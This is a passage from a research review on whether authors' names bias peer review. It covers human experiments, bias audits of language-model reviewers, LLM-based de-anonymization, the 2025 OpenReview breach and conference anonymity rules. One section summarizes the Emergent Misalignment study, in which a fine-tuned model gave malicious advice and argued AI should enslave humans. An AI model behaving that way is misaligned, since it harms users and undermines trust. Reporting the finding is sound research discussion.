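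This is the most direct evidence on whether authors' names give useful information to someone who also reads the submission, and it suggests that they add little. It calls for caution, though, because reviewers had already selected all the talks, which makes differences among them hard to predict. Later publication is also an imperfect test, because the editors who decide it may see the authors' names too.

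### Weak and null results

The oldest large trial found a much smaller effect. Between 1987 and 1989, the economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers submitted to the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review. According to Tomkins and colleagues' summary of her 1991 results, authors at the top and bottom institutions did about as well under either system, while authors at mid-tier institutions, foreign authors and authors outside academia did better when reviewers saw their names. The multiplier for the top 50 institutions was about 1.02, almost no effect.

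Later writers disagree about what Blank found. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (Nielsen, Baker and colleagues, 2021) also describes her experiment as showing no shift in the relative ratings of high-ranked and lower-ranked universities. But *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that double-blind review significantly reduced acceptance rates for authors from top-ranked institutions. The two accounts that report no shift are more detailed.

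Nielsen and colleagues ran an experiment with 4,147 scientists in astronomy, cardiology, materials science, political science, psychology and public health. Each scientist rated an abstract from their own field. Within a field, the abstracts differed only in the author's affiliation, which was a high-status American university, a lower-status American university or a lower-status university elsewhere. The scientists scored originality, credibility, significance and clarity, for a total between 4 and 20.

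The affiliation made almost no difference. Across all six fields, any plausible effect on the total score was smaller than 0.3 points. Nielsen and colleagues also measured attention by asking whether the scientists would open the full paper if they came across the abstract online, and asked whether they would choose it for a conference talk. Over the whole study, two of 36 comparisons reached significance, about what chance would produce. One of these was opposite to the expected direction, with political scientists less likely to want the abstract from the high-status university. The results held among participants who correctly answered a check on the affiliation they had seen.

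This was an online survey with nothing at stake, and Nielsen and colleagues accept that effects may be larger in real reviewing. Participants had also agreed to read the abstract, so the survey did not measure whether scientists skip abstracts from obscure universities.

The conflict with Huber and colleagues probably arises partly because a university's name is a weaker cue than Vernon Smith's. A university employs thousands of researchers, good and bad, so its name is weak evidence of one abstract's quality, whereas Smith has a Nobel Prize. Text length explains the difference less easily. In the worked example, a name should matter most when the reader has little else to go on, as with an abstract. Yet the scientists who had only an abstract seem to have ignored the affiliation, while Smith's reviewers, who had the whole paper, were influenced by his name.

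### Language models as reviewers

A language model keeps no memory between separate requests, so researchers can show it the same paper thousands of times and change only the author's name. This makes for a much cleaner experiment than any with people, who cannot review a paper twice as if for the first time. The results also have a practical use, because language models may have substantially modified up to about 17% of the sentences in reviews at top computer science conferences, according to an estimate that Howell and colleagues cite.

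Howell and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on ten papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The model had recognized who wrote six of the ten, so they removed the real authors' names and rewrote the titles and abstracts. They then attached 40 invented names and four real universities, two prestigious (Harvard and Stanford) and two less prestigious (Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus). They asked five questions about each combination, repeated each question 50 times, and collected 402,500 responses.

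The model recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often when it saw an author's identity, a drop of about a quarter of the 6.7% average rejection rate. It gave papers from low-prestige universities slightly lower quality scores, by 1.0% when it played the editor and 0.6% when it played a reviewer. The editor's penalty appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences, and it remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The model also recommended rejecting low-prestige papers 0.5 percentage points more often, but this result was less robust. Women fared worse relative to men at low-prestige universities than at Harvard and Stanford.

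The headline drop of a quarter in rejections deserves less weight than the small prestige penalty. For each question the team collected 80,000 responses with a name and only 500 without, so the 1.7-point difference amounts to eight or nine extra rejections among the 500 anonymous reviews. It is also an odd status effect, since half the named papers came from low-prestige universities. Having any named author seems to have helped, whereas in Huber's experiment an unknown name did more harm than no name. The ten papers had already passed review at a leading journal, so few of them were close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect status to matter more for weaker papers, but they did not test any.

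*Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used more recent models and papers closer to alignment research. Five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, rated 600 ICLR 2026 submissions sampled from across the range of human ratings. Each prompt described the author instead of giving a name, for example as "a senior researcher well known in the field" with over 100,000 citations, or as a less established researcher with few publications. All the models except GPT-5.6 Sol gave the senior researcher's version scores 0.2 to 0.6 points higher on ICLR's scale of 0 to 10.

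The effect remained when the models read the full main text. Averaged over the five models, the gap between high and low reputation was 0.39 points with only the abstract, and 0.32 with either the abstract and introduction or the full main text. The size of the gap is uncertain, because Zhao and colleagues elsewhere report 0.18 for what appears to be the same setup as one of the 0.32 results. A bare description of the author's reputation is also a more explicit cue than a name on a title page, and a model may assume it is expected to use that description.

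Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found no effect of author affiliation. He gave 165 ICLR 2026 manuscripts to two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, with no affiliation, a prestigious one or an invented low-prestige one. Qwen's average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 respectively, and Pixtral's varied just as little. Alharbi had also planted 145 errors in some of the manuscripts, which let him test whether the models check a famous institution's work less carefully. Affiliation made no significant difference in that test either.

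Both models were poor reviewers, though. Human reviewers' average scores ran from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances, while the models gave every group between 7.0 and 8.1. With an ordinary prompt, they caught only 12.1% of the planted errors. A model that hardly distinguishes bad papers from good ones has little judgment for a name to distort, so the null result is better evidence about these two models than about the effect of names. The models in Zhao's experiment did somewhat better, with ratings that correlated with human ratings at about 0.35.

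In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) had four older models score abstracts with an impressive or weak fake CV attached, or with a famous researcher's name as first author. A weak CV lowered scores more consistently than an impressive CV or a famous name raised them, and fame had less influence in computer science than in other fields. Many abstracts already had the top score, so to leave room for change, the team focused on the lowest-scoring tenth when testing for increases and the highest-scoring tenth when testing for decreases. But extreme scores tend to drift back toward the middle after any change to the prompt, which would produce the expected pattern even without bias. The experiment did not include a neutral CV, which would have shown how much of the effect was drift.

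A simulation in *Science Utopia?* (2026) comes closer to testing in-group trust, the extra credence people give to members of their own research community. Model reviewers saw the author's details and were then also told how they were connected to the author in a network of collaborators. The added information changed scores by 0.000 points on average, with an interval from -0.038 to 0.037. This is weak evidence about people, because a model has no friendship with the author to protect and no future favor to expect.

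### Applying the results to alignment research

None of these experiments focused on alignment papers. The closest are the model audits, which used ICLR submissions that may have included some alignment papers, and the WSDM experiment, which took place at a computer science conference. The rest of the human evidence comes from finance, economics, orthopedics, psychology and a few other sciences.

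Every reader had also been asked to judge the work. A reviewer for a finance journal has agreed to read a manuscript and send the editor a report, whereas someone looking through LessWrong chooses what to open. The WSDM bids and Huber's invitations come closest to that choice, and names made a difference in both, but those researchers were choosing unpaid work rather than something to read for their own purposes. A forum reader can simply skip a stranger's post, so the attention effect on a forum could easily be larger than the ten-point gap between Smith's invitations and Inoua's.

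The experiments also measure recommendations, which are not the same as beliefs. A reviewer might recommend Smith's paper because people will want to read it, without being any more confident that it is right. Only Nielsen and colleagues asked directly how credible the results were, and the affiliation did not notably affect the answers. The credence effect, strictly defined, therefore has less support than it first appears from Huber's numbers.

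*TASTE* found that safety research is hard to judge from a text, which is some reason to expect larger effects in alignment. Nielsen's scientists are a counterexample, since they had little text to go on and still did not use the affiliation.

Someone could test this by copying Huber's design with an alignment paper co-written by a well-known researcher and a newcomer. The hard part would be finding enough reviewers, because Huber and colleagues invited 3,299 people, many times the Alignment Forum's membership, to get 534 reviews of one paper.

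## How often reviewers find out who wrote an anonymous paper

Conference organizers have much less control than experimenters over whether a paper's reviewers know its author. A reviewer of an anonymous paper may recognize the dataset, look up the title, or have read the preprint months earlier, and will then judge the paper much as a single-blind reviewer would. How well double-blind review protects little-known authors therefore depends on how often reviewers find out who wrote a paper.

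### Guessing from the paper

*Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (Le Goues, Brun and colleagues, 2017) analyzed reviewers' guesses about authorship at three software conferences in 2016. ASE covers automated software engineering, and OOPSLA and PLDI cover programming languages. An optional item on the review form asked reviewers whether they thought they knew who at least one author was. Those who did could make a guess and explain the basis for it, and only the program chairs saw the answers. A guess was correct if it matched any one author.

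| | ASE | OOPSLA | PLDI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews | 1,029 | 636 | 1,154 |
| Reviews with no correct guess | 90% | 74% | 81% |
| Reviews with a guess that got an author right | 72% | 85% | 74% |
| Papers with at least one correct guess | 25% | 50% | 44% |

Most reviews came from people who did not know who had written the paper, or at least did not say so. Every paper had at least three reviews, though, and at OOPSLA half the papers had at least one reviewer who correctly named an author (last row). One such reviewer is enough to influence the discussion that follows.

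Some papers were much easier to identify than others. PLDI papers had about four reviews each, so if correct guesses had fallen on papers at random, about 57% of papers would have had at least one, instead of 44%. The 13% of PLDI papers that drew three or more guesses accounted for 40% of all guesses. Le Goues and colleagues conclude that better anonymizing a fairly small number of papers could prevent a lot of guessing.

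Authors can remove a careless reference, but they can't easily disguise what they work on. At ASE, reviewers most often said they had guessed from the paper's topic (75 responses). Others pointed to an obvious giveaway, such as a reference to the authors' earlier work, dataset or code (31), or had reviewed or read a draft before (21).

Reviewers who called themselves experts on a paper's topic guessed who wrote it more often than others did, but were generally no more accurate. At PLDI, experts guessed in 34% of their reviews and were right about three-quarters of the time, so roughly a quarter of expert reviews correctly named an author. Alignment researchers are a small community and tend to know one another's projects, so the expert figure is probably the better guide when people in the field review an alignment paper.

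Reviewers also guessed wrong. Committee members admitted to the chairs that they had been sure a colleague wrote a paper and had been mistaken. At PLDI, reviewers accepted 7% of papers with no guesses, 22% of those with a correct guess and 25% of those with only wrong guesses. This suggests that the higher acceptance rates did not come from knowing the real author. Le Goues and colleagues think reviewers may associate good papers with researchers they know, and so be readier to guess when they like a paper. Believing that a respected colleague wrote a paper could also make a reviewer kinder to it, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. There was no such pattern at ASE.

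The study probably misses some cases, since reviewers could know who an author was and leave the question blank. Le Goues and colleagues think this risk is small, because 83% of OOPSLA's committee took part even though members could opt out. The question may also have prompted guesses from reviewers who would never have thought about authorship otherwise. The six researchers disclose that they had all helped run the conferences and supported double-blind review.

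### Looking the paper up

When a paper has been posted as a preprint, reviewers can look up who wrote it instead of guessing. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed reviewers at ICML 2021 and at EC 2021, a smaller conference on economics and computation. After the reviewers had submitted their initial reviews, the researchers used an anonymous voting service to ask whether they had searched the internet for any of their assigned papers. Coming across a paper by accident, such as while looking for related work, did not count.

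At ICML, 269 of 753 respondents (36%) said they had searched online for a paper they were reviewing, as did 41 of 97 (42%) at EC. Only 16% of ICML's reviewers answered the survey, compared with 51% at EC. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the true share is higher, because people who had deliberately looked for the authors may have been reluctant to say so even in an anonymous survey. Neither conference had a clearly stated policy on searching.

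These are shares of reviewers who searched at least once, so they overstate how often a search revealed who wrote a particular paper. Many searches would also have found nothing, since only 1,934 of ICML's 5,361 submissions (36%) were on arXiv before the end of review. If the respondents were typical and everyone who searched looked up every assigned paper, reviewers would have found a preprint for about 13% of their assigned papers. Adding the reviewers who had seen the preprint beforehand raises this to about 15%, which is within the range Le Goues and colleagues found for guessing. The calculation is rough, because some papers were online somewhere other than arXiv and many searchers probably looked up only one or two papers.

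Rastogi and colleagues also asked whether reviewers had already seen papers outside reviewing. ICML reviewers had to answer for each paper they reviewed, and they had seen the paper in 8.4% of the 7,594 answers about papers with preprints. EC's chairs asked reviewers about papers in their area that they were *not* reviewing, and the figure was 20.5%. Rastogi and colleagues attribute the difference to EC's smaller and closer community, which again suggests that alignment papers are more exposed than the ICML average.

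Reviewers were somewhat more likely to have seen preprints from prominent institutions. At ICML, Rastogi and colleagues ranked institutions by how many papers each had published at the previous year's conference, and gave each paper the rank of its authors' highest-ranked institution. Reviewers had seen 10.9% of preprints from the top ten ranks and 7.2% of the rest. The corresponding figures at EC were 21.9% and 18.3%.

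An older preprint has had more time to be noticed, so the team divided the answers into three groups by how long the preprint had been online (under 90 days, up to a year, and longer). Within each group they calculated a rank correlation between visibility and institutional rank, on a scale from -1 to 1, and then averaged the three:

T = (N₁τ₁ + N₂τ₂ + N₃τ₃) / (N₁ + N₂ + N₃)

Here τ is the correlation in a group and N is the number of answers in it. The three ICML correlations were 0.04, 0.10 and 0.03, averaging 0.06, which is weak but statistically significant with so many answers. The figure for EC was 0.05 and not significant. Rastogi and colleagues note that prominent institutions may work on more fashionable topics, which people would read about anyway.

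Authors from higher-ranked institutions were also more likely to post a preprint (a correlation of 0.12 at ICML). Reviewers are therefore more likely to be able to find these authors' names, and slightly more likely to have seen them already.

Preprints have become more common since then. Pranav, Storks and Lauscher (2026), in *The Double Bind*, checked 46,923 papers published at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language technology. The share with a preprint online before the submission deadline rose from 19.9% in 2023 to 47.8% in 2025. Between 2019 and 2025, it rose from 7.5% to 52.2% for the 50 institutions with the most publications, and from 7.9% to 35.8% for those outside the top 250. These are published papers, so the share among all submissions may differ. If the 47.8% share applied at ICML and reviewers still behaved as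 they did in 2021, they would learn who wrote about 20% of their papers by searching or prior reading.

Pranav and colleagues also surveyed about 75 language researchers, and 58% said that a preprint or social media had compromised a paper's anonymity at least once while they were reviewing. Elsewhere they give a figure of 90.7% for knowing the authors or institution, which is hard to reconcile with their detailed results. Some respondents had also seen other people's opinions of the paper on social media, with 15% reporting praise and 9% criticism. A reviewer who has seen a paper praised online may no longer judge it independently, whoever wrote it.

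### Asking a language model

A reviewer who suspects who wrote a paper can also ask a language model. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models a paper's title and abstract and asked them to rank five candidate authors from most to least likely. One candidate was the paper's real last author, and in the main test the other four worked on similar topics. The papers came from 2024 and 2025, after the models' training data ended, and the team removed any paper with an earlier version on arXiv.

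Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, ranked the correct author first 42% of the time, compared with 11% for twenty graduate researchers in machine learning.

Gloire and Mitra call this a nearly fourfold improvement, but picking at random from five candidates would succeed 20% of the time, so the model did about twice as well as chance and the researchers about half as well. The human figure comes from only 100 judgments, five from each participant. People choosing at random would get 11 or fewer right in only one or two of every hundred such studies, so something about the task may be odd. Perhaps the wrong candidates were often better known than the real author, or ties in the participants' confidence scores counted as misses. The 11% is a poor estimate of what experienced reviewers can do, and Gloire and Mitra accept that senior scholars might do better.

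The model's score also depended on which wrong names were on the list. It rose to 69% when those names came from a broad pool across academic fields. With more similar candidates from a different database, a second model, LLaMA3-70B, scored 37%, down from 40%. Real reviewers don't get a list of five names that is sure to include the author. Gloire and Mitra first let the models name authors freely, but the answers were too inconsistent to analyze.

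These results are a poor guide to what a reviewer could do now. Both models came out in 2024, and Gloire and Mitra ran them without internet access to make sure they inferred the author instead of looking the paper up. Today's models are far more capable, and one that can search the web could find a preprint in seconds. Gloire and Mitra regard their results as a conservative estimate. They also found that the models narrowed down junior authors about as well as senior ones, so being little known is not much protection.

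Language models threaten reviewers' anonymity too. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, used a model to search 147,367 anonymous ICLR reviews for ones by the same person. They did not try to match papers to authors. Nine people supplied 25 test cases and confirmed which retrieved reviews were their own. The top five results included a true match in 28% of cases (seven of 25), and the top 20 did in 44%. With so few cases the percentages are imprecise, but random guessing would almost never succeed. Reviewers who believe authors can identify them may become more cautious about criticizing powerful authors.

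### The OpenReview breach

The OpenReview breach made names public, so no one had to guess or search for them. According to ICLR, the 2026 conference's organizers learned of the fault at 10:09 a.m. Eastern time on 27 November 2025. OpenReview fixed it about an hour later, but an hour after that, the organizers heard that a dataset covering 10,000 submissions was already circulating. The dataset turned out to be larger, covering 45% of the conference. By early the next morning, someone had posted public comments on 600 papers identifying their reviewers. Third parties were also harassing reviewers and offering them bribes.

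The organizers then heard that people might have been using the fault since 11 November, so any change to a score during the discussion could have come from pressure or collusion. They decided against the simplest remedy, starting again with new reviewers, because they judged that the extra workload would be too large and would disrupt other conferences. They reset the reviews and scores, and replaced the area chairs so that anyone trying to influence a decision would no longer know whom to approach. The work took until late on 28 November.

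The new area chairs had to estimate how the discussion would probably have ended. ICLR put them in groups of three to consult one another on difficult papers and extended their deadline to 6 January. In its retrospective, ICLR reports that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to previous years, which the organizers took as a sign that the approach had worked. That is reassuring about the program as a whole, but area chairs could have favored familiar authors in close cases without changing the overall trend much. People who had seen names could also still remember them after scores were reset, and public copies of the dataset remained online until as late as 1 December.

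Other conferences that used OpenReview were less affected. ACL Rolling Review handles reviewing for most ACL conferences, and its *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) reports that nearly all of its reviews were already final when the breach happened. It found nine papers whose area chair or senior area chair had been exposed, and replaced those chairs as a precaution.

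### One alignment paper's route through review

Breaches on that scale are rare, but a well-known alignment paper can lose its anonymity without one. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then behaved badly on unrelated topics, for example by giving malicious advice and arguing that AI should enslave humans.

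ICML took submissions for its 2025 conference until the end of January and announced its decisions at the start of May. Betley and colleagues' preprint appeared on arXiv on 24 February with all eight authors' names, and members of the team announced it on LessWrong the same week. On 25 February the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the abstract on his widely read blog and listed every author. A reading group was discussing the paper by 12 March (MAI Alignment, *Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025). A version also appeared at an ICLR 2025 workshop. ICML then selected the paper for an oral presentation, which took place as scheduled on 15 July.

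Anyone reviewing the paper in March could therefore have learned who wrote it from a forum, a blog or a search for its main result. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk he gave after the paper came out, Owain Evans guessed that "a bunch of people" in the audience had seen it on Twitter. There is no public record of whether the ICML reviewers had seen it too, and the paper might well have received the same scores if they hadn't.

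This was an unusually prominent paper, and the typical ICML preprint in 2021 had reached only about one reviewer in twelve. But announcing work early seems more common in this part of the field. In Pranav and colleagues' survey, 22% of researchers in a group of areas that included safety and alignment promoted their papers before submission, compared with 7% in a group that included machine translation and work on languages with little data. The survey was small and the first group also covered areas unrelated to alignment, so the difference is only suggestive.

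### What conferences allow

ICML's rules permitted all of this. When Rastogi and colleagues wrote in 2022, neither ICML nor NeurIPS prohibited preprints. INFOCOM, a networking conference, was stricter and did not let authors post papers before acceptance. CVPR, the main computer vision conference, allowed preprints but banned authors from advertising submissions on social media, and its guidelines for 2027 still refer to a "media ban". CVPR also rejects without review any paper that is not properly anonymized, and bars external links that expand a submission's content, partly because they might reveal the authors.

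From 2018, ACL barred authors from posting or discussing a named version of a paper from one month before the submission deadline until the decision. They could submit a paper they had posted earlier if they told the program chairs and didn't update or advertise it during this period. The ban on updates was meant to stop authors from posting a placeholder before the period began and filling it in later.

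Critics argued that the rule was hardest on junior researchers, who needed the publicity and risked seeing someone else post similar work first. It was also easy to get around. One graduate student told Pranav and colleagues that researchers at better-resourced institutions could finish a paper a month early and post it. In Rastogi's data on ICML 2021 submissions with preprints, 918 went online in the last month before the deadline and 1,016 had gone online earlier. A rule like ACL's would have applied to nearly half of them, but reviewers had seen similar shares of the two groups, 8.6% of the earlier preprints and 8.1% of the later ones. Some of the affected authors would presumably have posted sooner under such a rule.

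ACL dropped the rule on 12 January 2024, starting with the 15 February deadline. Submissions must still be anonymous, but authors may now post and discuss named versions at any time, though ACL warns them not to overpublicize these. Authors must tell ACL Rolling Review if a named preprint exists. Reviewers who learn the authors' identities must tell the area chairs, but ACL asks them not to tell the other reviewers. ACL Rolling Review says it gives priority to reviews by people who don't know who the authors are, and program committees can give awards for work that its authors did not publicize.

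The approach depends on reviewers being honest and on enough qualified people not having heard of the paper. Finding such people should be easy for an obscure paper and difficult for one like *Emergent Misalignment*, which the best-qualified reviewers are the most likely to have read. Unlike the old rule, the approach gives an area chair a way to tell whether a reviewer knew who wrote the paper.

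The change probably contributed to the sharp rise in preprints that followed, although the share of papers posted as preprints had been growing for years. Pranav and colleagues found no evidence that the old rule had protected researchers at less prominent institutions, and several of their interviewees cared more about conference costs and the quality of reviews.

Rastogi and colleagues suggest two easier measures. Conferences could tell reviewers plainly whether they may search for the papers they are reviewing. They could also require the anonymous version to have a different title and a reworded abstract, to make the original harder to find by searching. The second measure would be less effective against language models, which can match two descriptions of the same experiment despite different wording.

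Reviewers can also find out who wrote a paper if an earlier conference rejected it and revealed the names. ICLR reveals the names on all submissions, including the 8,408 papers rejected and 5,042 withdrawn in 2026. Many of their authors will have sent them to other conferences, where a reviewer who searches for the title could find the names and the earlier reviews. PLDI revealed the names only on accepted papers, and its chair argued that this let people submit rejected papers anonymously elsewhere, possibly to some of the same reviewers.

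Some journals and conferences have decided that anonymity isn't worth the effort. The American Economic Association dropped double-blind review for its journals, saying it did little to keep authors anonymous. In theoretical computer science, where posting papers early is normal, the ITCS conference, which once hid names only until the first review, encourages authors to post full versions of their submissions online.

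### STOC 2027 and the return of names

The largest recent step away from anonymity came from the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science. Its *Call for Papers* for 2026 required double-blind review, with no names, affiliations or email addresses on submissions. For 2027, STOC requires the names and affiliations of all authors, who must be human, and makes submissions public.

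In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the program committee attributes the policies to AI tools, which it argues have made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems, even for authors who do not understand the problem or why anyone studies it. The committee worried that it would have too many papers to discuss properly, that more of them would be mediocre, and that speakers would be unable to answer basic questions about their own work. It expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, and perhaps many more without new rules. The public list shows 1,665 papers at STOC, even though no author may appear on more than five.

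The committee gives three reasons for naming authors: authors should be willing to stand behind their work, names make it much easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest, and the other new policies would be hard to run anonymously. This last reason applies especially to a required video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require at least one listed author to be visible in the recording and give the talk in person, without an AI-generated presenter. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

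Making the papers public gives authors a reason to submit finished work and lets reviewers check the papers with language models without breaching confidentiality. According to the call for papers, authors were to post on arXiv before the deadline, but according to the committee's explanation, the organizers post the submissions themselves. Either way, the papers are not anonymous, so reviewers do not have to avoid finding out who wrote them.

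None of these reasons is that a name helps a reviewer judge whether a theorem is true. Names should help least with that in theory papers, since a reviewer can check a proof line by line. The committee mainly wants to know whether the author understands the work, and a paper's text no longer shows this reliably when an AI system may have written it. A talk is better evidence of understanding than a reputation, but it also shows the reviewer the author's face, accent and apparent age, and the reviewer may overrate a fluent speaker's paper.

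The committee doesn't discuss prestige bias in its explanation. Its 99 members adopted the policies by a vote after what they describe as intense debates, and they present all the policies as experiments for later conferences to keep or drop. After STOC notifies authors on 1 February 2027, a comparison with 2026 could show whether well-known authors did better once reviewers could see their names. But the comparison would be hard to interpret, because the number of submissions doubled and STOC introduced the videos in the same year.

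## Conference records before and after anonymity

The difficulty of comparing STOC before and after its new rules affects every study of conference records to some degree. Researchers compare papers that a conference treated differently for its own reasons, and then have to argue that nothing else important differed. But they can study thousands of real submissions with final decisions, far more than were available in the WSDM experiment.

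Most of these studies use ICLR because its public records include rejected papers and because it changed its rule on anonymity. Reviewers saw authors' names in 2017, but the conference has hidden them since 2018.

### ICLR before and after 2018

Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021), in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, collected 5,027 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2020. They measured a paper's prestige by the average citation count of its authors, ranked against the other submissions of that year. First they fitted a straight line to the scores from 2017 to 2019:

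average score = a + b × rank + c × rank × (1 if double-blind, 0 if not) + year effects

Authors are ranked from 0 for the most cited to 1 for the least cited. In 2017, the fitted score was 0.92 points lower at rank 1 than at rank 0, on a ten-point scale. If hiding names had removed a bias, this gap would have narrowed. The estimated change, c, was 0.10, which reduces the gap to 0.82, but a change of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.68).

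Sun and colleagues then argued that the effect might not be linear, and split each year's papers into thirds by prestige. Scores for the top third fell between 2017 and 2018 (p = 0.0035), while the middle and bottom thirds showed no significant change. No third changed significantly between 2018 and 2019, when reviewing was double-blind in both years. They concluded that anonymity removed an advantage in scores for famous authors without raising anyone else's scores.

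That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the small p-value suggests. A significant fall in one group and an insignificant fall in another do not show that the groups differ. The test for a difference is c, which was not significant. In the fitted line, scores fell in 2018 by 0.30 points for the most cited authors and by 0.20 for the least cited, so much of the drop for the most cited may have come from harsher scoring of everyone that year.

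Acceptance barely changed. ICLR accepted about half of its submissions in those years, counting papers invited to its workshop track, and many papers by prominent authors were good enough to get in without help from their authors' reputations.

Reviewers also disagreed more in 2018, when the spread of scores on the same paper widened significantly for the top and middle thirds. Sun and colleagues suggest that a name gives reviewers a cue they can agree on, and that without it they have to rely on the paper, which they are more likely to read differently. If so, some of the agreement in 2017 was weak evidence about the papers, since reviewers who follow the same name are not judging independently. ICLR was growing fast and recruiting new reviewers, which could also have increased disagreement, although the spread did not widen again in 2019.

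To check whether reviewers chose better when authors were anonymous, the team counted the citations that rejected papers received in the two years after they first appeared. Papers that ICLR rejected in 2018 had fewer citations than those it rejected in 2017 (p = 0.0016), which suggests it was rejecting fewer good papers. The difference was much larger for rejected papers that went online only after the decision, because reviewers were less likely to have identified who wrote them. But authors may post their best work first and hold back papers they have doubts about, so the papers posted late could have been weaker.

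Sun and colleagues also offer another interpretation. Novel papers often collect citations slowly. If famous authors could no longer get risky ideas through review on their reputation, reviewers may have rejected novel papers more often, and those papers would also have few citations after two years. The records are not enough to determine which interpretation is right, or to rule out that the new rule changed who submitted to ICLR.

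An unrelated change to the scoring scale seems to have mattered more. In 2020 ICLR replaced its ten-point scale with four possible scores (1, 3, 6 and 8). A drop of ten percentiles in the prestige ranking went with an acceptance rate about 3 percentage points lower in 2019 and about 1.8 points lower in 2020. A coarse scale may leave reviewers no room to add a small bonus for an author they admire. Again, this only compares one year with the next.

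Manzoor and Shah (2020), in *Uncovering Latent Biases in Text*, studied the same switch and divided the papers by whether they had at least one author at an institution in the United States or Canada. They chose this split because ICLR's founders and organizers came almost entirely from those two countries, so reviewers might have favored papers from there.

A difference-in-differences analysis compares the gap between the groups in one year with the gap in the next. If reviewers had simply become harsher on both groups equally, the gap would have stayed the same. Papers with a North American author scored 0.665 points higher in 2017 but only 0.297 points higher in 2018. This fall in the gap was significant (p = 0.024), though its 95% interval is wide, from 0.05 to 0.69 points. The gap narrowed because the North American papers' scores fell, which counts against the idea that the other papers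 had improved. The gap between papers grouped by the authors' apparent gender did not change significantly.

Manzoor and Shah then looked for the same effect in the wording of the reviews. They trained a classifier to guess from a review which group the paper belonged to. To account for differences in topic between the groups, they divided its performance by that of a classifier given only the abstract. The ratio fell by 0.166 after the switch (p = 0.002), so the 2018 reviews contained less information about where the authors worked.

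Manzoor and Shah repeated the analysis on 2018 to 2019 and 2019 to 2020, when the rule did not change, and found no significant shift. But the estimated increases of 0.138 and 0.118 points together put the gap at about 0.55 in 2020, most of the way back to where it started, although the new scale makes that figure hard to compare. Their source for affiliations also changed, from the papers themselves in 2017 to authors' registered email addresses afterwards. An address from a general provider does not reveal an institution, so the second method probably put more papers in the wrong group, which would narrow the measured gap in 2018 even if reviewers had not changed. This effect would not show up in the later comparisons, because those years all relied on email addresses.

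Both studies also depend on the same year of single-blind reviews, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had used data from a different conference.

### Comparing one conference with another

Some researchers compare conferences that hide authors' names from reviewers with conferences that show them, rather than following one conference through a change. In *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?*, Seeber and Bacchelli (2017) studied 21,535 papers from 71 large computer science conferences in 2014 and 2015. They counted a paper as newcomers' work if none of its authors had published more than two earlier papers at that conference. Newcomers' papers made up a smaller share of those published at single-blind conferences, where reviewers see authors' names, and this was especially true of papers by newcomers who had published plenty elsewhere. Reviewers may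 favor names they know from previous years, or close-knit conferences may prefer to keep names visible and would publish few outsiders under any rule.

*Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* shows that the choice of metric can reverse a finding about prestige bias. It covered 2,439 papers accepted at 56 computer systems conferences in 2017 and compared the most prominent author of each paper. Measured by number of publications, these authors were more prominent at single-blind conferences (272 on average against 231), as one would expect if a well-known name helps a paper get accepted. Measured by h-index, which rewards having many well-cited papers, they were more prominent at double-blind conferences (35.8 against 33.4). Both differences were statistically significant. The most competitive conferences tended to be double-blind, and they attract highly cited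 authors for reasons unrelated to reviewing.

Whether blinding appears to have an effect can depend on the choice of average. Seeber and Bacchelli describe two analyses of the same data on prolific authors. The first compared means and found no effect of blinding, while the second compared medians and found one.

### Preprints under double-blind review

Preprints let researchers compare papers from the same year under the same anonymity rule. If reviewers can look up who wrote the anonymous papers that have preprints but not the others, prestige should matter more for the papers with preprints.

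Bharadhwaj, Turpin and colleagues (2020) studied about 5,050 submissions to ICLR 2019 and 2020. They sorted the papers into four bins by the reputation of each paper's two most prominent authors. Within each bin, they compared acceptance rates for papers that were on arXiv before the reviews came out and papers that were not. In the top bin, ICLR accepted papers with an early preprint more often than the rest (p = 0.02). In the bottom bin, it accepted them less often, though this difference was significant on only one of the two measures of reputation. Among papers with middling review scores, the differences in the top and bottom bins were both significant.

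As the worked example predicts, reviewers who said they had little experience in a paper's area accounted for most of the difference in scores. They rated preprinted papers by well-known authors higher, and preprinted papers by little-known authors lower, than similar papers without a preprint. Experienced reviewers showed no significant difference.

The comparison's weakness is that authors choose whether to post their papers early. A famous laboratory may post its strongest papers, and a student may post one that another conference has already rejected. Either habit would produce the same pattern even if reviewers never looked up who wrote a paper. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also ran many one-sided tests, and they say that their results are only correlations.

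Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to account for paper quality using 10,297 ICLR papers from 2018 to 2022, of which 1,486 had been posted online before the review deadline. They paired each of these with a paper that had not been posted early but was similar in 18 respects, including year, topic, length, the authors' citations and the rank of their institutions. The papers posted early had an acceptance rate about 10 percentage points higher.

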